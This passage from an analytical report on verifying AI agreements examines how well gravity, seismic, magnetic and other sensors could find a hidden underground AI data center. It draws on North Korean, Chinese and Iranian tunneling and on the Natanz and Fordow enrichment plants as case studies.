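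The point formula overstates the signal at short range. If the halls formed a single floor 6 meters high and 140 meters across, the change at 100 meters would be about 120 microgal. Hills cause larger errors. Raising a gravimeter by 2 centimeters changes its reading by about 6 microgal, as much as the whole cavern does at 500 meters. An extra meter of rock underfoot adds about 110 microgal. Surveyors take readings on a grid and correct each one for the shape of the land. According to *Mobile and remote inertial sensing with atom interferometers* (2013), people looking for an underground structure usually begin by assuming its likely shape, depth and density so that they know how large a signal to expect, which a verifier can't do with no idea what is under a mountain.

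A gravity gradiometer measures how quickly gravity changes with height. It subtracts the reading of one sensor from that of another directly above it, and vibration cancels out because it shakes both equally. The unit is the eotvos (E), a change of 0.1 microgal per meter. Above a compact cavern,

change in gradient = 2 × G × missing mass ÷ distance³

which for the example site is about 33 E at 100 meters and 0.26 E at 500 meters.

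Physicists at the University of Birmingham have built a gradiometer that drops two clouds of very cold atoms, one a meter above the other. Laser pulses split each atom's wave along two paths and bring them back together, and gravity shifts the resulting interference pattern. In *Quantum sensing for gravity cartography* (2022), Stray, Lamb and colleagues moved the instrument along an 8.5-meter line above a service tunnel between two buildings. The tunnel was 2 meters wide and about 2 meters down, and they detected it with a signal eight times as strong as the noise. They located its center to within 19 centimeters horizontally, but the estimated depth ranged from 1.3 to 4.2 meters.

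The Birmingham instrument took ten minutes to reach an uncertainty of 20 E. Over the example site at 100 meters, it would need an hour or two of averaging to give a clear signal. Stray and colleagues expected practical instruments to become 10 to 100 times more sensitive within five to ten years. Because the signal falls with the cube of the distance, a hundredfold improvement would extend the range for the example site only from about 120 meters to 550.

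Researchers have since tried taking readings from moving vehicles. The Birmingham group ran a gradiometer on a ship in 2023, first in harbor and then in the open sea, according to the University of Birmingham's *Quantum sensor for gravity gradiometry successfully validated at sea*. *Strapdown quantum gravimetry enables sub-nautical-mile GNSS-free navigation at sea* (2026) describes a quantum gravimeter that took readings on a road at 100 km an hour. Repeated readings agreed to within about 6,300 microgal, which is nearly 40 times the example site's signal at 100 meters.

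Aircraft still rely on older gravity gradiometers. *Rotating Capacitive System for Measurement of a Third Order Gravity Gradient* (2026) lists only two families of precision gradiometers that can survey from the air, both from Lockheed Martin, and notes that the aircraft's turning contaminates any such instrument's readings. Happer and colleagues put the limit for airborne gradiometers at 0.5 to 1 E. At 1 E, an aircraft flying 100 meters above a hillside could in principle detect the example site under 220 meters of rock, but it could also detect a natural cave or an old mine of the same size.

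A search on foot would be slow. Taking readings every 50 meters requires 400 readings per square kilometer. At ten minutes each, a single instrument would need 76 years to cover 10,000 square kilometers of mountains, not counting the walk between points.

### Vibration and sound

Fans, pumps and transformers shake the rock around them, and a geophone, which is a magnet and coil on a spring, turns that movement into a voltage. With at least three geophones, an analyst can work out where the machine is. Higher frequencies give a sharper location but fade sooner. Happer and colleagues calculated that reliable records at the highest useful frequencies, around 250 hertz (Hz), require geophones within 20 to 60 meters of the source in soil, or 200 to 600 meters in solid rock. For the speed at which the ground moves, in micrometers a second, they gave the approximation

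speed = 2.5 × (100 m ÷ distance) × √(watts of vibration entering the rock) × losses in the rock

Suppose the example site's machinery puts 1 watt of vibration into the rock at 100 Hz. With moderate losses, the ground 500 meters away would move at about 0.2 micrometers a second. A geophone's own noise is about 0.003 micrometers a second in a band one hertz wide, so the hum would be easy to detect. At 2 km the motion would be about 0.002 micrometers a second, slightly below the geophone's noise, and an analyst would have to average a long recording to recover it. The 1 watt is a guess, because the share of a machine's vibration that reaches the rock varies enormously.

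Digging is much louder. In a test that Happer and colleagues reviewed, a laser aimed at the ground detected a boring machine running at 1 MW about 50 meters below. The instrument measures small frequency changes in light reflected from a moving surface and requires no equipment on the target. But turbulent air can raise its noise to between 300 and 1,000 times that of a geophone, and the JASON group thought it impractical for listening to bare ground from more than a fraction of a kilometer away. Vents and exhaust stacks are better targets because they vibrate more.

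Geologists can also create their own vibrations with explosives or heavy machines and record the echoes. This is one of the few methods that can show a cavern's shape and size. It works to a range of roughly 100 meters, but is very hard to do in secret.

### Magnetic fields, resistivity and radar

Electrical machines produce magnetic fields, which rock weakens only slowly at the frequency of the power grid. A field falls to about a third of its strength over one skin depth:

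skin depth in meters = 500 × √(resistivity ÷ frequency)

The skin depth, the distance over which rock weakens a field to about 37 percent of its strength, is about 2,200 meters at 50 Hz in granite with a resistivity of 1,000 ohm-meters, and 220 meters in wet clay at 10 ohm-meters. Distance matters more than the rock, because a machine's field weakens with the cube of the distance and at 1 km is a thousandth of its strength at 100 meters. Happer and colleagues thought that ordinary coils, averaging for 100 seconds, could detect a weak source at 1 km if natural noise from distant lightning did not drown it out. Nobody had yet measured how much field a typical underground facility leaks.

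Power cables are easier to find than machines. The JASON group heard that airborne magnetic sensors could detect power lines up to 40 km away, and lines buried as deep as 100 meters. If the sensors perform that well, burying the last few kilometers of the example site's power supply would hide it from cameras but not from an aircraft carrying these sensors with permission to fly over.

Chávez and Yao (2026), in *Quantum's Quietest Branch*, think that quantum magnetometers can map underground areas, but they dispute a claim about the sensors' range. After commandos rescued an American airman in Iran in 2026, news reports said a CIA quantum magnetometer had detected his heartbeat from far away. Chávez and Yao call this almost certainly false, since such sensors pick up a heartbeat only from centimeters away in a shielded room.

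A resistivity survey can detect a cavity because air conducts electricity far worse than most rock. A crew puts rows of electrodes into the ground, passes a current between them and measures the voltages, or uses coils to induce the current. Happer and colleagues cite a prospectors' rule that such methods can detect a cavity at depths of up to about three times its diameter. By that rule, a hall 15 meters wide would be detectable down to about 45 meters.

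A company working for the US Air Force hoped to double or triple that range. Unusually uniform rock helped it locate a mining tunnel in Alaska that was 2.5 meters wide and 25 meters down. It also found the depth of a 5-meter tunnel under Texas in 1995, but a later attempt there went less well. The company already knew where both tunnels were. The method needed detectors every 4 meters across the whole area, and groundwater interfered with it, so the JASON group rated it "not promising."

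Ground-penetrating radar sends radio pulses downward and times the echoes. An echo from 20 meters down in rock takes about 400 billionths of a second to return. The pulses may reach a few tens of meters in dry granite but often only a meter or two in wet clay, so radar used on top of a mountain can't detect a facility deep inside it. Radar could help an inspector already inside the facility, because a second hall behind the wall of a declared one might be within range.

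### Muons

Cosmic rays produce particles called muons when they hit the upper atmosphere. More muons get through where rock is missing, so a detector that records their directions can image what lies above it, rather like an X-ray. In the 1960s the physicist Luis Alvarez used detectors under the Second Pyramid of Giza to look for hidden chambers and found none. In 2017 other physicists used muons to find a previously unknown void in the Great Pyramid.

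A pyramid stands in the open, but to image a buried hall, the muon detector has to be in a borehole or tunnel below it, or on the far side of the mountain. A hundred meters of rock also stops more than 99 percent of the muons, so each image takes a long time. Happer and colleagues judged the method completely impractical for finding underground structures. Despite the pyramid result, it remains so for a foreign intelligence agency, although an inspector allowed into a tunnel below the hall could use the method.

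The table gives approximate ranges for the example site and similar facilities.

| Method | What it responds to | Approximate range | Where the instrument has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Missing rock | 100 to 500 m | On the ground above, or in a low aircraft |
| Geophones | Running machines, digging | Up to 1 km | In the ground nearby |
| Seismic imaging | Shape of the cavern | 100 m | On the ground above, with explosives or heavy machines |
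| Magnetic sensors | Running machines | 1 km | Near the site |
| Power-line mapping | Current in cables | 40 km, or 100 m underground | In an aircraft or vehicle |
| Resistivity | Air, water and metal in the ground | Three times the cavern's width | On the ground directly above |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Boundaries between rock and air | Tens of meters at most | On the ground, or inside the facility |
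| Muon imaging | Missing rock | Depends on the position | Below or beside the cavern |

### Covert and open collection

The JASON group rated five kinds of sensing as promising: imaging that shows changes over time, power-line monitoring, vibration sensing, spectral analysis of escaping substances, and chemical or biological sensors. The last two suit a weapons plant but not a data center, which releases no unusual chemicals unless it burns fuel on site. The group rated gravity gradiometers "uncertain." It also noted that nearly every earlier report had said no single method was enough, and that analysts have to combine instruments with human sources.

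Most of the instruments have short ranges, so a country that bans overflights and visits can keep them away unless someone plants them secretly. Happer and colleagues proposed small sensors that an aircraft could drop at night, such as geophones on spikes. Each would need enough power to run for a long time and a way to send its data undetected. Some observations work better from near the ground. Hot air from a vent makes the scenery behind it shimmer, and the group calculated that an observer 3 km away with a 6-centimeter lens could easily see this against distant hills. A satellite looking straight down would see almost no shimmer, because the ground is too close behind the hot air.

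If an agreement allowed the equipment, inspectors could openly lay out hundreds of geophones, set off small charges and spend weeks measuring gravity across a grid. Seismic imaging, one of the best ways to map a cavern, is hardly possible without the host's consent.

### The tunnels under the Korean border

Since 1974, South Korea and its allies have been searching for tunnels that North Korea dug under the demilitarized zone between the two countries, apparently to send troops through. Their experience shows how detection methods perform against a determined digger. The zone is 151 miles long and 2.5 miles wide, according to PBS (2005), and searchers had found four tunnels beneath it by 1990.

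A South Korean patrol found the first North Korean tunnel in 1974 after seeing steam rise from the ground and hearing noises, according to Traveller's *Tourists can explore North Korea's secret tunnels beneath South Korea*. The second was found in 1975. The Korea Times reports that searchers looking for the third had a tip from a defector who had helped dig it. They still struggled to find the spot, because the defector knew it only from the northern side. The U.S. Army attributes the discovery to chance. On June 10, 1978, an explosion, apparently from a faulty dynamite charge, was detected in an old borehole. Engineers dug toward it and reached the tunnel on October 17. The fourth tunnel was 145 meters down in bedrock, according to Korean War Educator's *Topics*, and troops dug their own tunnel to reach it in March 1990.

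By the time of the JASON study, the hunt for North Korean tunnels had lasted 23 years and involved hundreds of people. Searchers had used aerial photographs, seismic listening, electromagnetic sounding between boreholes and a fleet of drilling rigs. North Korea had masked the vibrations of its blasting with other military noise. Happer and colleagues concluded that the successes came mainly from defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and that the instruments mostly helped to locate precisely a tunnel that somebody had already reported. They also concluded that structures more than about 30 meters deep are very hard to find, even for searchers who can work on the ground above.

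Choe (2012) reported in the New York Times that nobody had found a fifth North Korean tunnel despite thousands of drilling operations. The National Interest's *North Korea's Most Lethal Weapon Isn't Nuclear Weapons (It's Underground Tunnels)* gives estimates of 16 to 20 tunnels still undiscovered. The searchers may have missed them, or the defectors may have been wrong and the tunnels don't exist. Empty boreholes can't settle the question, and a verifier who searched for hidden data centers and found none would face the same uncertainty.

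The Korean tunnels were much harder targets than the example site. For a long, thin tunnel,

change in gravity = 2 × G × missing mass per meter ÷ distance

The fourth tunnel was about 2 meters wide and 2 meters high, so at a depth of 145 meters it changed gravity by only about 1 microgal. The example site would change it by 77 microgals at the same depth. Its running machines would also make noise, while a finished infiltration tunnel is silent. But the searchers in Korea knew that every tunnel had to cross one narrow strip, whereas a host could put a data center under any suitable mountain.

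### Recognizing a data center

After finding a cavern, analysts still have to work out what it is. In *Detection of subsurface structures with a vehicle-based atom gravity gradiometer* (2025), Zhang, Zhong and colleagues surveyed a wooded plot behind their institute in Wuhan, China, where they had noticed an underground entrance and suspected an air-raid tunnel. A conventional gravimeter showed a change of about 150 microgal, almost the same as the example site would cause at 100 meters. They then drove a quantum gradiometer over the plot in a minivan and saw two dips in the gradient, a pattern too complex for a simple tunnel. When the building's managers let them in, they found a basement room and a water tank, half a meter below the surface.

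Using the gradiometer, Zhang and colleagues estimated the depth of water in the tank at 1.81 meters, close to the 1.85 meters measured directly. But they built their model after seeing the rooms and measuring their dimensions. The results of even a perfect gravity survey would hardly change if a host moved computers into an empty cavern, because 770 racks weighing 2 tonnes each would replace less than 1 percent of the mass of the missing rock.

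To learn what a cavern is for, an analyst has to look at what goes in and out. A steady power draw of 100 MW would rule out a fuel store, a shelter or a command post of ordinary size, but not a cryptocurrency mine or some uranium enrichment plants. Happer and colleagues suggested attaching small sensors to power lines, because distortions in the current can reveal the kind of equipment it feeds. This method may not distinguish a data center from an aluminum smelter, since both convert alternating current to direct current.

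Training can leave a more specific pattern in power use, which can rise and fall within seconds because the chips pause at each step to combine their results. Operators often smooth these swings to protect their equipment and the grid, and other computing jobs can cause similar swings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider it difficult to tell what chips are doing from power use and similar outside measurements when the state that owns them is trying to deceive the verifier.

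Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the grid frequency, because their steel cores stretch and shrink twice in each cycle. Teague and colleagues estimated that a listening buoy could pick up the hum of a large underwater cluster from 5 to 20 km away in shallow sea. But ships' generators, offshore platforms and pumping stations make sound in the same narrow band, as does every substation on land. An analyst would have to show that the source stays in one place, has the right overtones and matches no declared installation.

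Pumps and fans are also common in places such as mines and waterworks, so the way they run may be more informative than their noise. A mine's drainage pumps work harder after rain, while a data center has to remove heat in proportion to the electricity it uses. If the pumping rises and falls with the site's electricity use, cooling is a likely explanation, although the heat might come from an industrial process.

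A fiber-optic cable is limited evidence of whether a site holds a training cluster. A command post also needs one, and a training cluster can manage without a fast connection because its training text fits on a few hard drives that someone can carry in.

Chips are the hardest evidence to explain away. A cavern that receives thousands of accelerators and draws 100 MW is a data center, since a warehouse wouldn't need that much power. Scher and Thiergart expect chip tracking to be more reliable than detecting secret data centers. However, an analyst watching the tunnel entrance would see only a few closed trucks.

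Repairs continue long after those trucks have gone. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100 chips that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour. Technicians have to reseat cables, clean optical parts and replace failed chips, so people and spare parts keep passing through the entrance. An archive or a fuel store needs very little of this traffic, but a busy command post could have just as much.

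## Tunnelling in North Korea, China and Iran

Governments have dug so many military tunnels that a verifier looking for a hidden cluster would start with a long list of candidates. A common figure for underground military facilities worldwide is more than 10,000. Happer and colleagues wrote in 1999 of "hundreds" of underground installations, although North Korea alone probably had thousands by then. The totals depend mostly on whether they include artillery shelters and covered bunkers. At least a dozen countries, including Switzerland, Sweden and Taiwan, have put aircraft hangars inside mountains. North Korea, China and Iran have all dug on a large scale while keeping foreigners out, so their tunnels are some evidence of how well a state could hide a cluster.

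### North Korea

The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *North Korea Military Power* calls North Korea's tunneling program the largest and most fortified in the world, with an estimated "thousands" of underground facilities and bunkers. These sites protect leaders, nuclear and chemical weapons, missiles, supplies, troops and arms factories. Some of the tunnels hold only a few vehicles. The program grew out of the Korean War, when bombing by the United States and its allies devastated every major city in the North.

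No public list supports the agency's figure of "thousands". *The Largest Underground Sites in North Korea* (Bogle, 2022) gives a firmer figure of more than 2,500 publicly verified sites, most of them artillery positions, factories, stores, air bases or missile bases. Other estimates go as high as 14,000, but they would include shelters under apartment blocks and bunkers that are not really underground. Many of the uncounted sites are basements that could not hold 100 MW of computers, so the gap between the figures doesn't mean that searchers have missed four-fifths of the military tunnels.

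Estimates of the sites' size are much less reliable than the count of sites. Bogle often estimates a site's area by drawing lines between its visible entrances and measuring the space they enclose. At Tonghungsan, a factory that may make missile parts, this gives at least 291,000 square meters, more than twice Lefdal's floor area. At Sonjesan, a site of unknown purpose, the four entrances enclose 95,700 square meters, but Bogle puts the visible spoil at about 100,000 cubic meters or more. Because rock expands when broken, that much spoil would come from a space of roughly 67,000 cubic meters, enough for 11,000 square meters of halls 6 meters high. The real floor area is therefore less than an eighth of the enclosed area, unless the diggers carted most of the spoil away. They may have, since many North Korean sites have no spoil heaps at all. Even 67,000 cubic meters is almost three-quarters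 of the rock that would have to be dug out for the example site.

Outsiders learned about these places mainly from satellite images and from people who left. In 2015 a South Korean military journal reported that the US Army had drawn largely on defectors' accounts to map a network of secret underground refuges for North Korea's leaders, according to OODA Loop's *US has mapped North Korean underground escape facilities* (2015).

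Analysts have often known a site's location but not its purpose. Hagap, a tunnel complex in North Korea's northern mountains, became public in 1998. Twenty-four years later, Bogle still could not tell whether it was meant for enriching uranium or storing the national archives. The site was unfinished, so analysts had no deliveries, power use or waste heat to study, as they would with a working cluster.

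North Korea's shortages of electricity and chips are a bigger obstacle to a hidden cluster than its rock. The country generates very roughly 25 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 2,900 MW, so the example site would take 3.5 percent of the national supply. A government that puts weapons first could free up that much by cutting power to other users. Chips would be harder to get, because the country can't make advanced ones itself and in 2017 the UN Security Council banned exports of machinery and electrical equipment to North Korea, which covers computers. Smugglers evade the ban, but they would have to bring in about 12,500 eight-chip servers and a steady supply of spare parts.

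North Korea might be able to afford such a site. The Defense Intelligence Agency cites an estimate that the country makes $860 million a year from cybercrime. At that rate, stealing the $3 billion needed for the example site would take three and a half years. Hackers have since become much more successful. In February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in a single theft, which the FBI blamed on North Korea.

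### China's missile tunnels

The Pentagon also estimates that China has thousands of underground facilities and builds more each year. These facilities hold warheads, missiles, command posts and supplies for the other armed services. The estimate appeared in the annual report that The Washington Times (2023) covered and again in the one that The Week's *Inside China's expanding underground bunkers, nuclear arsenal* (2024) drew on.

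The best-known tunnels belong to China's missile force, and the Chinese press calls them the Underground Great Wall. Hsiao (2009), in *China’s “Underground Great Wall” and Nuclear Deterrence*, traces the commonly cited length of more than 5,000 km to Chinese and Hong Kong press reports of December 2009. A Chinese army newspaper had described the project in 1995, and state television had shown it in 2008.

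The figure is therefore China's own, and accounts differ on what it measures. Some describe one connected network, but a newspaper column reposted by China Digital Times describes a running total of separate tunnels that average 10 km, half of them dug in the 15 years before 2009. Hui Zhang, who once worked in China's nuclear weapons program, writes in the Belfer Center's *China's Underground Great Wall* that army engineers reportedly began work in 1985 and finished in 1995. If half the length was dug after that, the total must include later projects.

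Phillip Karber, a former Pentagon official whose Georgetown University students spent three years on the subject, said in WHQR's *Team Ignites Debate Over China's Nuclear Tunnels* (2011) that a typical complex has about 10 km of tunnel and an opening for every kilometer. At that rate, 5,000 km of tunnel would mean 500 complexes with 5,000 openings. If the tunnels were 6 meters wide and 6 meters high, China would have removed 180 million cubic meters of rock, about 2,000 times as much as the example site needs. Even if the true length were a tenth of the published one, China would have dug the equivalent of 200 example sites, so the uncertainty about length hardly affects whether it could dig one more.

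The public dispute was about how many warheads the tunnels held. Karber suggested that such a long network might protect far more than the few hundred in US estimates, perhaps 3,000, though he said he didn't know the number. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control researcher, replied in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011) that the number of warheads was limited by China's supply of plutonium, not by the length of its tunnels. Leaked US government estimates put China's plutonium production at 1.7 to 2.8 tonnes. At 4 to 8 kilograms per warhead, that was enough for probably no more than 375 warheads and certainly no more than 700. Lewis also traced one of Karber's figures, 2,350 warheads, through Chinese blogs and an anonymous internet post to a Hong Kong magazine, which had apparently copied its numbers from a 1986 American article.

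Counting tunnels can't show how much computing power a state has hidden, because the supply of chips limits a hidden cluster as the supply of plutonium limits an arsenal. The limit is looser for chips. China shut down its two military plutonium reactors, but it makes its own AI accelerators, buys others and needs them for ordinary business. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites more than 250 AI data centers built or announced by mid-2024 and identifies projected capacity of 750 billion billion operations a second. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and the example site would need 13 percent of them. A diversion of that size is possible, but it would be noticeable in good records.

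A simpler reason to dig more tunnel than the missiles need is to give an attacker more places to hit. Acton (2011) recalls in *The "Underground Great Wall"* that in 1979 President Carter approved a plan to build 4,600 silos for 200 American missiles and move the missiles among them, so that a Soviet attack would have had to hit every silo. President Reagan canceled the plan. A host could hardly move an AI cluster around in this way, because each spare hall would need its own 100 MW supply and cooling, and the operators would have to stop training for every move. Empty missile tunnels would add to a verifier's list of candidate sites, but the verifier could rule out most of them because they have no power connection.

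Hui Zhang thinks China revealed its missile tunnels on purpose, because an enemy who knows that the missiles can survive is less likely to strike first. Karber's students learned how crews used the tunnels from two television dramas made by the missile force's own studio. A state hiding a cluster to evade an agreement would gain nothing from such publicity, so the fact that outsiders learned about the missile tunnels is poor evidence that they would find a cluster.

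### Project 816

Project 816, an underground plutonium plant near Fuling in southwestern China, is the strongest historical example of successful hiding. China approved it in 1966, started digging in 1967 and gave up in 1984, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Project 816* (2010). Foreign specialists knew of two other Chinese plutonium complexes but learned of this one only when China opened it to tourists in April 2010. The Federation of American Scientists' *Former Chinese Nuclear Site Now a Tourist Attraction* (2010) reports that the tunnels are 21 km long and that China had declassified the site in about 2003.

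bne IntelliNews' *Project 816* quotes a blogger's figure of 60,000 soldiers working for 18 years. If that is even roughly right, a very large number of people kept the secret, or at least kept it out of foreign newspapers. It counts against the idea that somebody always talks.

How much this example counts depends on who didn't know about the plant. Karber said in 2011 that "we knew nothing about it," but American agencies may have known and kept quiet. China was also far more closed in those years than it is now, and satellite coverage was thinner. And the plant never ran. Karber described it as a finished reactor held in reserve for use after a nuclear war, whereas the panel says that the builders never completed it. On the panel's account, China hid a very large excavation, with no reactor heat or plutonium to detect.

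The hole was also too slow to dig. *China's Historical Plutonium Production* blames delays in the underground construction for the cancellation.

The site would still be one of the better ones in China for an AI cluster, which would need both concealment and cooling. Planners chose the Wu River valley from 90 candidates because its mountains offered concealment and the river could cool the reactors.

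### The military complex near Beijing

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex about 30 km southwest of Beijing. The site covers about 6 square kilometers. Satellite images showed at least 100 cranes, and work had begun in mid-2024, according to a summary in Asia Times. A former US intelligence official told the Financial Times that the complex was probably a new command center with partly buried bunkers, meant to replace the Cold War one in the Western Hills (Construction Briefing, 2025).

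The images are inconclusive. Renny Babiarz, a former US government imagery analyst, saw "several possible underground facilities" with possible passages between them, but wanted more data, according to The Tribune. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taipei think tank, thought the site looked more like an administrative center or a large training base than a nuclear bunker.

Webster, an Atlantic Council fellow writing in a personal capacity, goes further in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*. He conjectures that the complex could hide a very large data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks). He points out that the site has room for a single large campus, and that a nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. But he also says that a command center would explain the guards and the digging,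 and that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there.

The claim that the lake would mask the heat is the weakest part of the argument. A campus the size of Colossus 2 would warm a lake of 2.5 square kilometers by about 10 K, so the lake would stay ice-free through a Beijing winter while its neighbors froze, making the heat easier to detect. If January images showed the lake frozen as usual, they would be evidence against a large cluster that used it for cooling, but not against one with cooling towers.

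Electrical equipment would also be informative, but only at the upper end of the range. If the complex has 3 million square meters of offices that use 20 watts per square meter, it needs 60 MW without any AI accelerators. An analyst who saw a 150 MW substation could not tell whether the other 90 MW was spare capacity or supplied the example site. A 1,000 MW connection would be very hard to explain by office use. Procurement records showing tens of thousands of accelerators going to the site's military owners would be better evidence than either.

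Webster adds that a government committed to a covert program would try to conceal the evidence. That is true, but it doesn't support the conjecture, because it would apply equally to any fenced site in China. China's motive is also unclear, since no agreement currently requires it to declare its clusters and it is building hundreds of data centers in the open. It might want to protect one from sabotage or bombing, in which case the complex would be a hardened, closed site whose purpose was hidden.

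### Iran

Iran has released footage of its tunnels but no list of them, so estimates of the program's scale are poor. In October 2015 state television showed a long tunnel full of missiles, and a commander said there were such bases in many provinces, up to 500 meters underground. In 2023 Iran unveiled Eagle 44, an underground air base with F-4 Phantom fighters. It said it had more bases to show but did not give Eagle 44's location, which is probably in the south.

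Iran revealed its underground missile silos in the summer of 2011, but they had apparently been visible in commercial satellite images since 2008, according to The Space Review. A silo is easier to spot than a computing cluster under a hill because it has to open to the sky.

### What the tunnels lack

All three countries can dig far more than the example site needs. They differ much more in their ability to supply the other things a cluster requires. The power figures in the table are rough averages, calculated from annual generation of about 25 terawatt-hours in North Korea, 10,000 in China and 380 in Iran.

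| Country | Digging | Power | Cooling water | Chips | Skilled staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Over 2,500 verified sites | 2,900 MW; the example site would take 3.5% | Enough beside the larger rivers | UN import ban; no advanced chipmaking | Capable hackers and weapons engineers, but no known large cluster |
| China | "Thousands" of sites, by the Pentagon's estimate | 1,100,000 MW; under 0.01% | Plentiful in the south, scarce around Beijing | Domestic and imported accelerators | Many people who already run large clusters |
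| Iran | Missile bases, silos and at least one air base; no reliable count | 43,000 MW; 0.2%, but with severe summer shortages | Scarce inland, ample on the coast | US export controls; no advanced chipmaking | Many engineers, but no known large cluster |

Only China is strong in every column, and it would still have to choose sites carefully. Most existing tunnels would make bad data centers because they were built for uses that need little power or cooling. Missiles mainly need shelter and an exit, so a 10 km missile complex would use 1 MW, even at a generous 100 watts per meter for lights, fans and pumps. Parked aircraft give off no heat. A command post with 2,000 people might use 2 MW, assuming one kilowatt per person for computers and air conditioning.

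The example site's halls and plant rooms would fit in a missile complex with about 2.6 km of tunnel 6 meters wide, although the links between chips would be longer than engineers prefer. Removing the heat would be harder. If five of the complex's ten openings drew air in at 10 meters a second and the other five blew it out 15 K warmer, they would remove about 33 MW, or about a third of the site's heat. This would also create a strong wind in every entrance tunnel and five warm vents on the hillside.

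Water is often missing as well. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a missile base at Yongnim in North Korea with barracks at the mouth of a narrow valley and tunnel entrances at its upper end. The location protects the tunnels well, but there is little water so high up. A valley that drains 10 square kilometers, with 70 centimeters of rain and snow running off each year, has a stream that averages 0.2 cubic meters a second. The example site's heat could bring all of that water from freezing to boiling. Cooling towers would evaporate only about a fifth of the stream, but they would have to stand in the open.

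Underground factories are better candidates for hiding a data center. The one at Kanggye, which makes ammunition and short-range missiles, lies inside a hill 1.8 km long and employs an estimated 20,000 people, according to Bogle. A factory of that size already has industrial power, roads and daily traffic, and hydroelectric dams are nearby. Underground nuclear plants come closest to meeting a data center's needs. Krasnoyarsk-26 and Project 816 had rivers to carry off reactor heat, and an enrichment plant needs a large, steady supply of electricity.

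A host could also upgrade a poorly suited tunnel by laying a power cable and a water pipe to it. However, analysts may have twenty years of images of the site, which they could compare with new ones to look for the added grid connection, water intake and outfall.

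## Natanz and Fordow compared with an AI cluster

Iran also buried two uranium enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, and other states learned about each before it had enriched any uranium. These discoveries are probably the best-known reason to think that a hidden AI cluster would be discovered too.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of it, most power reactors need up to 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent. Natanz and Fordow both used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so engineers connect them in groups called cascades.

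### Natanz

Digging at Natanz, in central Iran, began in about 2000. Builders put up two halls in an open pit and covered them with concrete and earth. Each hall is roughly 25,000 to 32,000 square meters, according to outside estimates. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, described the site to reporters. US intelligence had probably been watching it already, but when it started is not public. By December the State Department was releasing details of a suspected enrichment plant there, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

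The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked Iran about the Natanz site in September 2002. Its director general planned to visit in October but did not get there until February 21, 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). Iran then declared a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges, with more than 100 casings already installed, and a main plant for over 50,000.

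Iran's silence until then may have been legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) pointed out that Iran did not have to declare a plant until 180 days before uranium arrived. During the February visit, Iran accepted a stricter rule requiring it to report any new plant as soon as it decided to build one.

### Fordow

Fordow is much smaller than Natanz and lies inside a mountain about 20 km north of Qom. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) says that commercial satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Brannan's *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* concluded that work on the enrichment plant itself began between January 2006 and June 2007.

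The earlier digging is harder to explain. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), the Washington research group where Brannan worked, first thought the site had been an ordinary military tunnel, one of many in Iran. ISIS's *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran* suggests that the nuclear program took it over some time after March 2005. Iranian officials told inspectors that they had changed the number of centrifuges in each cascade to fit the space, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. But documents that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 suggest that Iran had planned an enrichment plant there from the early 2000s. Someone looking at the tunnel entrances in 2004 could not have told which account was right.

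Iran reported the Fordow plant to the IAEA on September 21, 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France announced it. US officials said at the time that they had followed the site for several years. Inspectors arrived on October 26 and found pads, pipes and cables for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, but no centrifuges yet. A building outside held transformers and water chillers. Iran planned to start the plant in 2011.

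Several governments had already given the IAEA extensive details of the plant's design, and these matched what the inspectors found. Somebody must have obtained the plans or talked to people who knew them, because a satellite could not have supplied those details.

Iran said it had built Fordow so that enrichment could continue if someone bombed Natanz. That explains hardening the plant but does not, on its own, explain keeping it secret. The IAEA replied that Iran's late declaration of Fordow made the agency less confident that Iran had no other undeclared plants.

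### The strikes of 2025 and what followed

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025. Early in the campaign, it destroyed the electrical substation, main power supply building and backup generators at Natanz, while the underground hall showed no sign of a direct hit, according to World Nuclear News' *Grossi updates IAEA board on situation at Iran's nuclear sites*. On June 22, the United States joined the attack and dropped 12 of its heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, two to a crater, above the site's weak point, a ventilation shaft that led to the centrifuge hall. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) notes that the hall was reportedly at least 80 meters down and that one such bomb reportedly penetrates 60 meters.

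Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the next day in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that nobody could yet have fully assessed the damage underground, but he expected it to be very significant because centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. Computers are less delicate, but the example site would depend even more than Fordow on its cooling outlets and power supply. An attacker who knew where those were could shut the site down without reaching the hall.

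The strikes also ended most inspections, and since June 2025 inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, agreed to new procedures in September and canceled them in November. The United States and Israel began attacking again on February 28, 2026. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent just before the June 2025 war, but *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) says the agency can no longer give the amount or the location. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that four Western governments complained in November 2026 that this had gone on for a year and a half.

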